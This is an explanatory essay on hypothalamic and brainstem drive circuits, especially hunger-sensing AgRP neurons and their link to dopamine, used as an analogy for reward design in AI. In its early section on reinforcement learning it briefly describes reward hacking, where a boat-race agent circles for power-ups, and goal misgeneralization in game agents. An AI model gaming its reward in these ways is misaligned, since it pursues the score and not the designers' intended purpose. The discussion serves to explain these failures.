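# What innate behavior circuits in the hypothalamus suggest about reward design for AI

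## Reward functions, learned models and the hypothalamus

The hypothalamus is a small region at the base of the brain, present in every vertebrate. It regulates temperature, thirst, hunger, sleep and hormone release, and it contains groups of neurons that can trigger whole behaviors such as eating, attacking, mating or caring for young. Genes largely specify these circuits, so an animal doesn't have to learn that food is worth eating, but it does have to learn where the food is, which rivals to avoid, how to get home, and nearly everything else about its surroundings. A mouse therefore starts life with something like a fixed objective and learns a model of the world that differs at least slightly from every other mouse's.

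AI developers face a similar problem. They train a system to increase a numerical signal, and they want its behavior to keep serving the purpose behind that signal as the system learns to represent the world in ways nobody planned. Some neuroscientists and AI safety researchers think the hypothalamus and the brainstem below it are worth studying for this reason, since animals with fixed drives and unpredictable learned models mostly manage to eat, mate and raise young. Comparing the two cases requires some terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a score.

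### Reward, value and prediction error

A *reward function* is the rule that computes the reward signal. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) uses the example of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. Its reward function checks for checkmate and returns +1 to the winner and −1 to the loser. The program learns openings and sacrifices because they lead to wins, though the reward function contains nothing about them. With the two signs swapped, the same training would produce a program skilled at losing. In animals, the reward function is the innate machinery that makes some things good and others bad.

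A *value function* is the learner's estimate of how much reward will follow from a given state or plan. It is learned and can be wrong. A *world model* is the representation the learner has built of how things are and what follows from what.

Temporal-difference learning is a standard way to learn values. Suppose a mouse hears a tone, then sees a hatch open, then gets a pellet. The reward function returns 1 for the pellet and 0 for everything else, and at first the mouse assigns a value of 0 to both the tone and the open hatch. At each step the learner computes a prediction error,

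$$\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{next}) - V(\text{current}),$$

where $r$ is the reward that has just arrived, $V$ is the estimated value of a state, and $\gamma$ discounts rewards that lie further off (take it as 1 here). The learner then adds a fraction of the error, say half, to $V(\text{current})$. Over the first four trials the numbers run as follows.

| Trial | Error when the hatch opens | New value of the tone | Error at the pellet | New value of the open hatch |
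|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.6875 | 0.125 | 0.9375 |

The pellet and the reward function stay the same on every trial, but value spreads backward from the pellet to the hatch and then to the tone. After many trials, the values of the hatch and the tone approach 1 and both errors approach 0. If the pellet then fails to arrive, the error is 0 − 1 = −1. The tone comes without warning, so the mouse goes from expecting nothing to expecting a pellet, which now produces an error of about +1 at the tone's onset.

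Some midbrain neurons that release dopamine behave much like $\delta$. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) described recordings from monkeys in which these cells fired at unexpected juice, came to fire instead at a cue that predicted the juice, and paused when the predicted juice did not come. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone writes in Asterisk that the responses of *some* dopamine neurons closely parallel prediction errors.

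Nothing in the table requires a world model. A mouse that has also learned which events lead to which others can do more. If the pellets make it ill, it can infer that the tone no longer predicts something good before it hears the tone again.

### Three ways for the objective and the learner to come apart

Reward hacking, or specification gaming, is getting high reward through behavior the designer did not want. Chen and Macosko cite a program that was supposed to win a boat race. It learned to drive in circles collecting power-ups instead, because the scoring rule was flawed and gave more points for that.

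Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward function is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a video game that rewarded them for reaching a coin at the right end of each level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training, so training did not force the agents to distinguish between them.

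The grounding problem is how a fixed drive can respond to a concept the brain learns for itself, when the genome could not specify in advance where that concept would be stored or what form it would take. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, puts this problem at the center of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). On his account, a learning algorithm in the cortex builds everything a person knows from scratch, and the result amounts to an enormous store of unlabeled entries like "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". One of those patterns might encode the fact that a friend of a friend finds you attractive. That pattern has to trigger an innate social reaction, yet the genome contains no information about which neurons will hold it, or whether any will. Marblestone gives the example of feeling shame after making a mistake in front of a scientist one admires,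 even though no gene encodes "scientist".

### The parts of the brain, and how researchers switch them on and off

The brainstem connects the spinal cord to the rest of the brain and controls breathing, swallowing and many reflexes. From bottom to top, its parts are the medulla, the pons and the midbrain. The hypothalamus sits just in front of and above the midbrain, below the thalamus. The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the forebrain (smooth in mice), handles most perception, planning and, in people, language. Under it lies the striatum, which receives input from nearly the whole cortex and helps select actions and estimate their value. The dopamine neurons described above sit in two neighboring areas on the floor of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. They send long fibers up to the striatum and parts of the cortex, where their signals change the strength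 of connections.

Much of the evidence on innate behavior comes from three techniques that require putting a foreign gene into chosen neurons. Researchers typically breed mice in which only cells that express a particular marker gene make an enzyme called Cre recombinase, then inject a virus carrying a foreign gene that works only in cells with that enzyme.

- In optogenetics the cargo is a light-sensitive protein, originally from algae or other microbes. Light from an optical fiber opens a channel in the cell membrane and makes the neuron fire within milliseconds. Other light-sensitive proteins silence it.
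- Chemogenetics uses an engineered receptor that ignores the brain's own transmitters and responds to a drug. An injection turns the neurons up or down for minutes to hours, and the animal needs no fiber during the test.
- Calcium imaging uses a protein that glows when it binds calcium. Calcium rushes into a neuron when it fires, so a microscope or fiber can follow activity while the animal behaves, with some lag behind the actual spikes.

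Switching on a group of neurons shows that its activity is enough to produce a behavior, at least when the whole group fires together, which may never happen naturally. Silencing the group tests whether the behavior depends on it. Imaging shows when the cells are normally active but not what they cause. Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023) calculated in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* that singling out a neuron type takes a median of three genes. A mouse line built around one gene will therefore often target several types at once. Hunger neurons are an exception, since *Agrp*, the gene that marks them, is highly active in only one or a few types.

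### A learning subsystem and a steering subsystem

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems by whether their parts learn from scratch. By his definition, a part learns from scratch if its output is useless early in life and becomes useful only through learning, as with a neural network that starts from random weights. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (2026), he estimates that more than 90% of the human brain fits this definition. This learning subsystem consists of the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, cerebellum and most of the striatum and its neighbors. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem, which contains largely innate circuitry that supplies drives, reflexes and teaching signals.

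If Byrnes is right, the learning and steering subsystems need separate sensory processing, because a genetically specified cue can drive a genetically specified response only through innate circuitry. Mice, for example, flee from a dark shape that expands overhead, which usually means a bird. The visual cortex may well learn to represent such shapes, but it does so in neurons that differ from mouse to mouse, so genes cannot wire those neurons to an escape circuit. Genes can instead wire that circuit to the superior colliculus, a visual structure on the roof of the midbrain whose circuitry is mostly innate. It is harder to explain how the steering subsystem uses learned concepts. Byrnes's answer involves short-term predictors, which he calls "Thought Assessors". These are circuits in the learning subsystem that learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do.

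Chen and Macosko, who adopt Byrnes's division, say that it separates the two subsystems by computation, not by evolutionary age. Both subsystems are ancient, and even fruit flies have a learning center, the mushroom body, alongside innate circuits. The division still resembles the "triune brain" that Paul MacLean popularized in the 1960s and 70s, in which evolution added a limbic layer and then a neocortex around a reptilian core. Biologists have abandoned that model because the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all three layers. Chen and Macosko also count compassion, social bonding and curiosity, not just base urges, among the drives that the steering subsystem encodes.

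### What the cell atlases add

Neuroscientists long expected the cortex to have the greatest variety of neurons, with one estimate of 1,000 types. Two 2023 atlases of the mouse brain allow a direct comparison between the cortex and other regions. Each team measured which genes were active in about four million individual cells and grouped cells with similar patterns into clusters, which serve as provisional types. Langlieb and colleagues found 4,998 clusters. Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, found 5,322.

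In both atlases, neuron types are most varied in the lower parts of the brain. Langlieb and colleagues counted how many types account for 95% of the mapped neurons in each small brain structure. The counts were highest in the midbrain, followed by the hypothalamus, pons and medulla. In the atlas of Yao and colleagues, one group of related neurons spanning the hypothalamus and the adjoining extended amygdala has 1,404 clusters, and two more covering the midbrain and hindbrain have 1,431 and 1,040. Together, these groups contain about three quarters of all 5,205 neuronal clusters, though they include some cells of the cerebellum. The excitatory neurons of the entire cortex, including the hippocampus, make up 517 clusters.

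Chen and Macosko, who also led the Langlieb atlas, interpret these data but add no new measurements. They argue that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum grow by adding more of the same cells. A general-purpose learning algorithm needs the same hardware whether it processes faces or music, so evolution can enlarge these regions much as engineers enlarge a neural network by adding parameters. The human lineage doubled the size of its cortex relative to chimpanzees in about six million years, which is easier to explain if no new designs were necessary. The hypothalamus and brainstem grow by adding new cell types, because each innate function has its own inputs, outputs and timing. Swallowing, for example, requires a circuit in the medulla to activate dozens of muscles in order and coordinate them with breathing, so that food does not enter the airway. Chen and Macosko, like Byrnes, compare these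 specialized circuits to "business logic", the part of a company's software that handles tax rules and special cases one by one.

They express the contrast as a power law. If $T$ is the number of neuron types in a region and $N$ the number of neurons, then roughly $T \propto N^{k}$, with $k$ below 1 in the learning subsystem and above 1 in the steering subsystem. With exponents chosen only for illustration, doubling the number of neurons raises the number of types by about 23% when $k = 0.3$ and more than doubles it when $k = 1.2$.

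This is decent evidence that genes specify the lower brain in much finer detail than the cortex. It is weaker evidence that this detail serves as a reward function, since a swallowing circuit needs special cells whether or not it helps train the cortex. Stimulation experiments are more relevant to that second claim. Chen and Macosko list cell groups that drive thirst, itch or nausea in rodents, as well as human patients who felt despair or shame when surgeons stimulated the midbrain or hypothalamus. The evidence for the division is also less independent than it looks, because Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with inspiring the subsystem concept and helping with the writing.

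The atlas data can be read in other ways too. "Few types" is relative, since Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *A molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas*, cite about 100 cell populations in the mouse's primary motor cortex alone. Chen and Macosko describe the lower brain's types as highly discrete, but Yao and colleagues describe them as numerous and closely related, with sharper differences between types in the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. Yao and colleagues also warn that some clusters may not be true types. If many of the lower brain's clusters are variants of a smaller number of types, the count depends on how finely the software divides them. The count could also be too low, since the method lost many midbrain and hindbrain cells. The two groups give nearly opposite accounts of the evolutionary history as well. Yao and colleagues suppose that the lower brain serves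 survival and has changed little, while the upper brain diversified faster. Chen and Macosko see continuing pressure for new types in the lower brain. Atlases of a single species cannot settle this disagreement.

Yao and colleagues found that neurons at the front of the hypothalamus closely resemble those in parts of the amygdala and the pallidum, a structure next to the striatum. Gene activity changes gradually between these regions, which is also a problem for Byrnes's theory. The theory puts the amygdala in the learning subsystem and depends on a functionally important border between it and the hypothalamus.

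### How genes can specify a drive

Instead of a wiring diagram, a genome contains genes for transcription factors, which are proteins that turn other genes on and off. Combinations of these proteins can give a cell its identity. Yao and colleagues found that transcription factors separate the mouse's cell types better than any other class of gene they compared. Just thirteen factors, each either on or off, could in principle distinguish 8,192 types, more than either atlas contains.

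Fruit flies show the scheme most clearly. According to the University of Michigan's summary of a May 2026 *Nature* study by Najia Elkahlah, E. Josie Clowney and colleagues, more than 8,000 kinds of neuron in the fly's cerebrum fall into fewer than 200 structural "ground plans". One set of regulatory genes sets up the ground plan, which fixes a neuron's basic shape. A second set produces finer differences in shape and connection. One ground plan connects a taste to stopping a behavior. Some of its neurons detect unpleasant food and halt feeding, while others detect the wrong pheromone and block mating. The same ground plan thus serves two drives, with a small genetic change between them. Earlier work had tied neurons' developmental origins to their function. In *Neuron hemilineages provide the functional ground plan*, Harris, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) used a heat-sensitive channel to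 activate groups of fly neurons that shared a developmental lineage. Some groups produced uncoordinated leg movements, others produced walking, and a few produced a complete takeoff. Clowney expects simplifying rules in mammals too, but says too little is known about the corresponding mammalian circuits to test for them yet.

In mammals, the best evidence comes from the timing of development. *Sensory input, sex and function shape hypothalamic cell type development* (Kaplan, Logeman and colleagues, 2025) tracked 147 neuron types in and around the mouse's preoptic area. This area, at the front of the hypothalamus, helps control thirst, temperature, sleep, mating and parenting. Nearly every adult type was already recognizable on embryonic day 16, a few days before birth, though the match to adult types was much less clear two days earlier. So these types exist before the animal has had any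 of the experiences they will help it respond to.

These cell types do not all mature at once. Kaplan and colleagues measured how far each type's gene activity was from its adult state at each age. The biggest shifts came around weaning and puberty. Neurons involved in social behavior tended to mature late, while those in areas that manage thirst, sleep and temperature matured earlier than the rest. In Harvard MCB's *The Development of Instincts at the Single Cell Level*, Kaplan says that cell types mature when the behaviors do, but that the data do not show which causes which.

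The team also tested how much this schedule depends on experience. Raising mice in the dark made no significant difference, and neither did removing most of their sense of smell or altering their sense of touch. Losing the cold sensor affected a few cell types. But in mice without a working vomeronasal organ, which detects pheromones, most preoptic cell types were altered at ten days old, and the cells resembled those of normal newborns. The difference had mostly disappeared by adulthood, although adult mice without a working organ mate, fight and parent abnormally. So genes determine which cell types form, but the circuits need at least one kind of sensory input to develop on schedule.

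### Animals without a cortex

If the steering subsystem can run behavior by itself, an animal should keep its basic repertoire after losing its cortex. Bjursten, Norrsell and Norrsell (1976), in *Behavioural repertory of cats without cerebral cortex from infancy*, removed the cortex from kittens and watched them grow up. The cats ate, drank and groomed themselves, and females mated and looked after their young. The cats used sight and touch to get around, and two learned to choose between visual patterns in a simple maze.

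Results in rats are similar, but the deficits are clearer. Carter, Witt and colleagues (1982) reported that infant rats without a cortex appeared to suckle normally. Whishaw, Schallert and Kolb (1981) found that decorticate adults could feed themselves but used their paws and tongues clumsily. In *Decortication abolishes place but not cue learning in rats*, Whishaw and Kolb (1984) tested decorticate rats in a pool with a platform to climb onto. The rats learned to swim to a platform they could see, but could not learn the location of a hidden one from the layout of the room, which normal rats do easily. On this evidence, rats without a cortex keep the drive to get out of the water and some simple learning, but lose the ability to map their surroundings.

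This is suggestive, but it isn't a clean test of Byrnes's division. The operation leaves the striatum and cerebellum in place. Byrnes assigns both to the learning subsystem, and they may account for the maze learning and more. A brain that loses its cortex in infancy also has years to reorganize.

### Disputes over the division

The steering subsystem can change. Chen and Macosko accept that puberty, body fat and social dominance alter the relative strength of drives. They compare this to updating a variable in a program, and contrast it with the wholesale retuning of connections in the cortex. Marblestone likewise accepts that the hypothalamus rewires somewhat, but much less than the cortex. This is a reasonable defense of the idea of a fixed objective as long as the genome provides for the changes, as with a drive that switches on at puberty. It would fail if hypothalamic circuits stored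 much arbitrary detail about an animal's own life, because the objective would then be partly learned. It is also unsettled how often a drive belongs to one dedicated cell type rather than a pattern across many, and recordings during fighting and mating complicate the assumption that each drive has its own cell type.

People also disagree about whether brains do reinforcement learning at all, partly because they define the term differently. In textbooks, reward usually comes from the environment, and the learner maximizes a discounted sum of future rewards. An animal computes its own reward internally, and maximizing a discounted sum may be a poor description of what it does. Byrnes uses "reinforcement learning" more loosely, in the tradition of the psychologist Edward Thorndike, for any system in which actions that turn out well become more likely, which plainly includes brains.

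Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, measured dopamine in mice and argued that a process of looking back from a reward to find its likely cause explains the measurements better than temporal-difference errors do. A single broadcast signal also looks too simple. In a 2026 experiment described in MIT's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*, Mark Harnett's group trained mice to control particular neurons through a brain-computer interface and found evidence of feedback tailored to individual cells. This is compatible with Byrnes's theory, in which the steering subsystem sends many kinds of teaching signal besides reward. Flies also seem to use many teaching signals. Marblestone notes that they have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each projecting to different compartments of the mushroom body.

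## Hunger: how a need changes what counts as rewarding

In the tone-and-hatch example, the reward function returned 1 for a pellet on every trial. Real mice value a pellet highly when starving and very little when they have just eaten, even if they know equally well where to find it. Hunger is a homeostatic drive, meaning it grows as the body's energy falls below a set point and fades as the energy returns. It may be the best-studied such drive, as Cassidy and Tong (2017) suggest in *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity*, and researchers can now trace much of the path from an energy deficit to the dopamine neurons.

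### AgRP neurons

The path begins in the arcuate nucleus, a small cluster of cells at the floor of the hypothalamus, with neurons that express the gene *Agrp*. These AgRP neurons release three substances that dampen the activity of other neurons. GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, acts quickly, neuropeptide Y (NPY) acts more slowly, and agouti-related peptide (AgRP) can affect eating for days. When a mouse fasts, its levels of leptin and insulin, which restrain AgRP neurons, fall. Its level of ghrelin, a stomach hormone that excites them, rises. The neurons fire faster, and the mouse goes looking for food.

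Researchers can produce the same behavior without fasting the mouse. When they switch on AgRP neurons with light or a drug, a mouse that has already eaten all it wants starts eating voraciously and will work for more food. Other goals then matter less to the mouse. Cassidy and Tong report that mice with active AgRP neurons take more risks, spend less effort on other mice and are less motivated to drink when thirsty. Killing these neurons in an adult mouse can make it stop eating and starve, although not every experiment has found this (Cassano, Barrile and colleagues, 2025, *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice*).

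Hormones explain only part of the rise in AgRP neuron activity during a fast. In *A hypothalamic circuit for anticipating future changes in energy balance*, Walker, Lowenstein and colleagues (2025) recorded these neurons continuously for almost a day. When they removed the food at lights-out, activity rose within an hour, before ghrelin, insulin or leptin had changed significantly. They traced this early rise to neurons in the neighboring paraventricular hypothalamus (PVH) that carry the marker gene *Sim2* and excite AgRP neurons. The *Sim2* neurons become less active when a hungry mouse sees food and more active when food disappears. Mice ate less for as long as the researchers silenced these neurons. AgRP activity therefore reflects both the body's current energy state and a forecast of it.

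### Silent before the first bite

The sight and smell of food silence AgRP neurons within seconds, often before a mouse has taken a bite. The textbook view had been that these neurons become active during a fast and stay active until a meal restores the hormones, but in 2015 several laboratories published recordings from awake mice. *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2015) found the rapid drop using calcium recordings. *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* (Mandelblat-Cerf and colleagues, 2015) measured electrical spikes directly and also found that firing drops around a meal.

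These neurons were nearly silent while an animal was eating, so it was now hard to see how they could make it eat. Zachary Knight, who led the first of these studies, initially concluded that they mainly control the search for food. In a 2015 UCSF announcement, he compared this to deciding to go to the grocery store, rather than deciding to take another bite.

His group's next experiment showed that the effect of stimulating AgRP neurons can outlast the stimulation. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) used light to stimulate these neurons in well-fed mice for an hour with no food present, then turned off the light and gave the mice food. The mice ate almost as much as they did after an overnight fast. Every mouse did so on its first trial, so the effect did not depend on learning. Even one minute of stimulation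 raised intake from 0.14 to 0.34 grams, and the effect leveled off after about 30 minutes of stimulation. Making the mice wait another half hour for food reduced their eating only modestly. This lasting effect is not a general feature of the circuits for eating and drinking. When the same procedure was used on a group of thirst neurons, mice drank only while the light was on.

NPY carries the lasting signal. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* (Chen, Essner and colleagues, 2019) describes the same experiment in three strains of mice, each with one of the three substances blocked. Mice without GABA or agouti-related peptide signaling ate as much as normal mice after the stimulation ended. Mice without NPY ate no more than usual. The researchers then left food in the cage and switched the light on and off every two minutes. Normal mice ate equally whether the light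 was on or off, but mice without NPY stopped within seconds of it going off. Returning NPY to AgRP neurons alone restored the lasting hunger. The researchers estimated that the signal takes about four minutes to build up and about 47 minutes to decay, which is long enough for a mouse to find and finish a meal.

But NPY can't be the only thing that sustains a meal. Mice that lack it from birth have roughly normal appetites and body weights. They also ate more when a drug kept their AgRP neurons active throughout the meal.

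### Is hunger unpleasant, or does it make food better?

Hunger could teach an animal in two ways. It could be unpleasant, so that the animal learns to do whatever relieves it, or it could make food more rewarding. Either would keep a mouse fed, but they are different reward functions. In the first, reward is how much an outcome reduces the energy deficit, and anything that lowers the hunger signal is rewarding. In the second, food provides the reward and the deficit multiplies it.

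In *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, Betley and colleagues (2015) argued that the activity of AgRP neurons, which drive hunger, is unpleasant and that animals learn from its relief. Mice avoided having these neurons activated, and came to prefer flavors and places paired with silencing them. On this account, when the neurons suddenly fall silent at the sight of food, the animal learns that what it has just found is a source of relief.

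Later evidence supports the idea that mice learn from a drop in AgRP neuron activity. In *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice*, Reed, Reichenbach and colleagues (2023) began stimulating these neurons before fed mice entered a distinctive box and stopped while the mice were inside. On later days, without stimulation, the mice ate more breakfast cereal in that box, even if it had contained no food during training. Silencing the neurons of hungry mice in an empty box had a similar effect. Activating the neurons with a drug, which wears off gradually, did not have this effect.

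Knight's group argued for the second view. In their 2016 study, Chen and colleagues gave mice strawberry and orange gels that contained no calories. They offered each mouse its less preferred flavor after half an hour of AgRP stimulation and its preferred flavor after sham stimulation. Four days of this reversed the mice's preference. In another test, pressing a lever gave the mouse five seconds of AgRP stimulation. Mice that had trained with food in the chamber pressed it vigorously and kept pressing after the researchers removed the food. Mice that had trained without food hardly pressed it. When given a lever that turned the stimulation off, the mice made no effort to use it.

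Relief alone does not easily explain the lever results. Each burst of stimulation ended after five seconds whether or not food was present, so both groups of mice should have felt the same relief. The stimulation apparently became attractive only because mice had eaten during it. But if AgRP activity only made food more rewarding, mice would have no reason to avoid it, and they would learn nothing from a drop in activity inside an empty box.

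*A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding* (Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues, 2026) proposes that both sides are right, because hunger is unpleasant in itself and also makes eating more rewarding. The evidence comes from dopamine.

### From hunger to dopamine

The team measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, the lower part of the striatum, while activating AgRP neurons with a drug. With no food in the cage, the average dopamine level did not rise, although brief bursts became slightly more frequent. The dopamine response to ordinary chow was much larger with the drug than without it. Silencing AgRP neurons in hungry mice sharply reduced the response to chow, so natural hunger also relies on these cells.

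AgRP activation increased the dopamine response only to food. It lowered the response to cocaine, and the response to a plastic tube also tended to fall, though not significantly. The mice had to learn that new chocolate-flavored pellets were food before hunger could strongly increase their response to them. The response was modest at first, but the same stimulation produced a much larger one two days later, after all the mice had eaten some pellets.

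Experiments on brain slices showed part of the mechanism. Dopamine neurons constantly receive small inhibitory signals. After AgRP activation, these signals arrived 0.62 times per second, compared with 1.32 in control mice, a reduction of 53%. This estimate comes from 31 cells in 12 mice, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 73%. Excitatory input did not change, so hunger makes dopamine neurons easier to excite without exciting them directly.

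The researchers stimulated AgRP fibers in six brain regions, one at a time, to find how AgRP neurons affect dopamine. Stimulating fibers in the PVH had by far the strongest effect. NPY injected there raised both eating and the dopamine response to food, while drugs that imitate agouti-related peptide or part of GABA's action did not. NPY inhibits PVH neurons that carry its Y1 receptor, and silencing those neurons directly had the same effects as activating AgRP neurons. Bacharach and colleagues suggest that the Y1 neurons normally excite cells in the ventral tegmental area that inhibit dopamine neurons, but they have not yet tested this last step. Cassidy and Tong had described a direct connection from AgRP neurons to the ventral tegmental area, but Bacharach and colleagues cite anatomical work that finds none in adult mice.

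The dopamine response also affects how much a mouse eats. Silencing dopamine neurons for the first five minutes after food arrived reduced eating over the next half hour, while silencing them ten minutes into the meal had no effect. When the researchers silenced the neurons only while a mouse was within two inches of the food, it approached just as often but ate much less. But hunger must also increase eating in at least one other way, because stimulating AgRP fibers in the lateral hypothalamus increased eating without significantly changing the dopamine response.

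These results make the proposed reconciliation plausible, but the study didn't test whether the mice liked or disliked the stimulation. The results also don't explain the empty-box experiments, in which mice learned from a fall in AgRP activity even though there was no food present to become more rewarding. The simplest reading is that the brain uses relief from hunger as a separate teaching signal. Nobody yet knows how much this signal and the increase in food's reward each contribute to ordinary learning about food.

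### Two needs, the same dopamine neurons

In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) tested whether hungry mice also respond more to signs of water, as they would if hunger simply made all dopamine neurons more excitable. Mice learned that one tone meant food was available at one port and a second tone meant water was available at another. They had five seconds to poke their nose into the correct port. After a night without food, they completed 68% of food trials and 29% of water trials. After a night without water, the figures were almost exactly reversed.

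The team imaged individual cells and found that food and water mostly share the same dopamine neurons, rather than each having its own. In hungry mice, 72% of 84 dopamine neurons responded to both tones, and cells that responded strongly to one tended to respond strongly to the other. The size of the response changed with the animal's need.

The researchers then activated AgRP neurons in mice that had eaten and drunk freely. The average response to the food tone rose from 2.40 to 6.05 standard deviations above the resting signal (z), while the response to the water tone did not change significantly (1.93 without stimulation and 1.45 with it). In five mice, correct food trials rose from 21.9% to 64.8%. Artificial stimulation produced a stronger dopamine response than an overnight fast did, so these results are better evidence of what AgRP neurons can do than of what they do during ordinary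 hunger.

A mouse learns which cues signal food, and an innate signal sets how much those cues matter at the moment. AgRP neurons don't need information about which tone means food. The mouse can learn about a new food source, or learn that an old one has run out, without any change to the hunger drive, and its hunger can rise and fall without erasing what it knows. This separation is a large part of how a fixed drive can work in animals with very different world models.

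The arrangement depends on something in the brain marking the learned cue as a *food* cue, and researchers have not found where that happens. This is a concrete case of the grounding problem. Bacharach and colleagues found that AgRP activity reduces the inhibition of dopamine neurons, but that alone should amplify responses to both food and water if the same cells handle both. They suggest that AgRP neurons might influence a food-specific subset of dopamine neurons, or might change how broadly responsive dopamine neurons process information about food. The overlap that Mamaligas and colleagues found favors the second option. The brain could single out food cues in the inputs to the dopamine neurons or much earlier, since fasting changes how a visual area of the cortex responds to food cues, possibly through a pathway from AgRP neurons via the thalamus and amygdala.

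It is also unclear what the mice had learned about the tones. They trained while mildly short of both food and water, so they had heard each tone in a state of need. A temporal-difference learner that treats hunger as part of its current state could store one value for the tone when hungry and another when full. Alternatively, the brain could store the fact that the tone predicts food and calculate the tone's value from the current level of hunger. The predictions of these two accounts differ only for an animal that has never felt the relevant need.

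Hunger can also make something without calories more rewarding. Cassano and colleagues gave mice 40% of their normal food and offered them saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories, before each day's ration. The mice drank more of it from the second day on. Activating AgRP neurons increased saccharin drinking in full mice, and inhibiting them reduced it in hungry ones. Hunger evidently makes sweetness more appealing, and sweetness usually but not always comes with calories. This is one reason modern foods can lead people to overeat. However, Reed and colleagues cite earlier work in which AgRP neurons stayed quiet after a mouse ate a new gel only if the gel contained calories. The first drop in activity is thus a prediction, which signals from the gut later confirm or correct.

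### Chewing on wood

Further along the pathway, researchers can make an animal perform the movements of eating without making it interested in food. Kosse, Ivanov and colleagues (2024), in *A subcortical feeding circuit linking an interoceptive node to jaw movement*, studied neurons in the ventromedial hypothalamus (VMH) that make a protein called BDNF. These cells receive direct input from AgRP neurons and from neighboring POMC neurons, which promote fullness, and they send fibers to a brainstem area that controls the jaw.

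The VMH-BDNF neurons suppress eating. Activating them cut the food intake of fasted mice by 99.8%, and inhibiting them made fed mice eat almost 13 times as much as usual in half an hour. But the inhibited mice did not seem to want food. They took longer to reach a pellet when the inhibition was constant, and often chewed their bedding or bit the wall and floor on the way. When given a wooden block instead of food, the mice spent about 9% of the session biting it. In tests of flavor preference and lever pressing, they showed no sign of finding the inhibition pleasant or unpleasant.

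Cassidy and Tong describe experiments in which activating GABA-releasing neurons in the lateral hypothalamus made mice consume whatever was available, including wood. Activating only those that project to the ventral tegmental area made mice gnaw at nearby objects while ignoring sugar farther away.

In normal feeding, the circuit that moves the jaw doesn't have to identify food, because other circuits bring the animal to something edible before the inhibition on the jaw circuit lifts. This arrangement is fairly safe because the parts usually operate together, so a mouse that starts moving its jaw while standing over a pellet will eat the pellet. If one part operates alone, the behavior still looks like eating but provides no energy.

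### A model of need and motivation

The silence of AgRP neurons during a meal raises a more general design question, which is how a system can keep pursuing a goal while the signal of its need is falling. *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons*, by Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), offers a mathematical answer. The model defines need as the deficit an animal can expect, given what it has just perceived:

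$$N(t) = D(t) + C(t).$$

Here $D$ is the current deficit, based on the distance from the set point, and $C$ is the predicted change in that deficit. Suppose a mouse is 40 units short of energy and finds food that should supply 30. Then $C$ is −30, and need drops from 40 to 10 before the mouse eats anything. If need drove behavior directly, the mouse would lose interest just as food came within reach. Simulated animals driven by need alone took longer to get food.

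The model therefore adds a second quantity, motivation, which accumulates from need once food becomes accessible at time $t_0$:

$$M(t) = \int_{t_0}^{t} \left[a\,N(s) - \text{leak}\right]ds.$$

The factor $a$ stands for other influences on motivation. The mouse acts when $M$ passes a threshold. If $a = 1$, the leak is 2 units per second and the threshold is 20, a steady need of 10 raises $M$ by 8 units per second, and the mouse acts after 2.5 seconds. A smaller need can also produce decisive action if it has time to build up.

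Kim and colleagues compared these two quantities with recordings from AgRP neurons and from lateral hypothalamic neurons that carry the leptin receptor. As hungry mice set off toward food and touched it, AgRP activity fell and activity in the lateral hypothalamic neurons rose. When food became inaccessible, AgRP activity rose again, but lateral hypothalamic activity stayed level. The need equation was the better fit for the AgRP neurons, and the motivation equation for the lateral hypothalamic neurons.

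The evidence is limited because each test used only about four to six mice. In the simpler tests, need with its sign reversed matched the activity of the lateral hypothalamic cells about as well as motivation did. Only a longer sequence of gaining and losing access to food distinguished the two. The accumulation in the model is also probably not the lasting NPY signal. Motivation in the model starts to build when food becomes accessible, whereas mice in the stimulation experiments built up a lasting hunger with no food present. The brain may have more than one way to keep an animal eating from when it finds food until it finishes.

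### Losing AgRP neurons early in life

Cassidy and Tong note that destroying AgRP neurons in newborn mice barely affects feeding, whereas destroying them in adults can lead to starvation. Some of the neurons' connections, including those to the PVH, form only about a week after birth, so the developing brain has many opportunities to compensate for the loss.

The compensation is incomplete. In *AgRP neurons trigger long-term potentiation and facilitate food seeking*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) killed most AgRP neurons in newborn mice with a toxin. As adults, the mice trained in a Y-shaped maze that always had food in the same arm. Normal mice learned to choose that arm, but the treated mice did not. On a board with 16 holes, four of which held pellets within reach, the treated mice poked into those four less often than normal mice did and into the others about as often. Disrupting only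 the AgRP neurons that project to a part of the thalamus caused a similar impairment.

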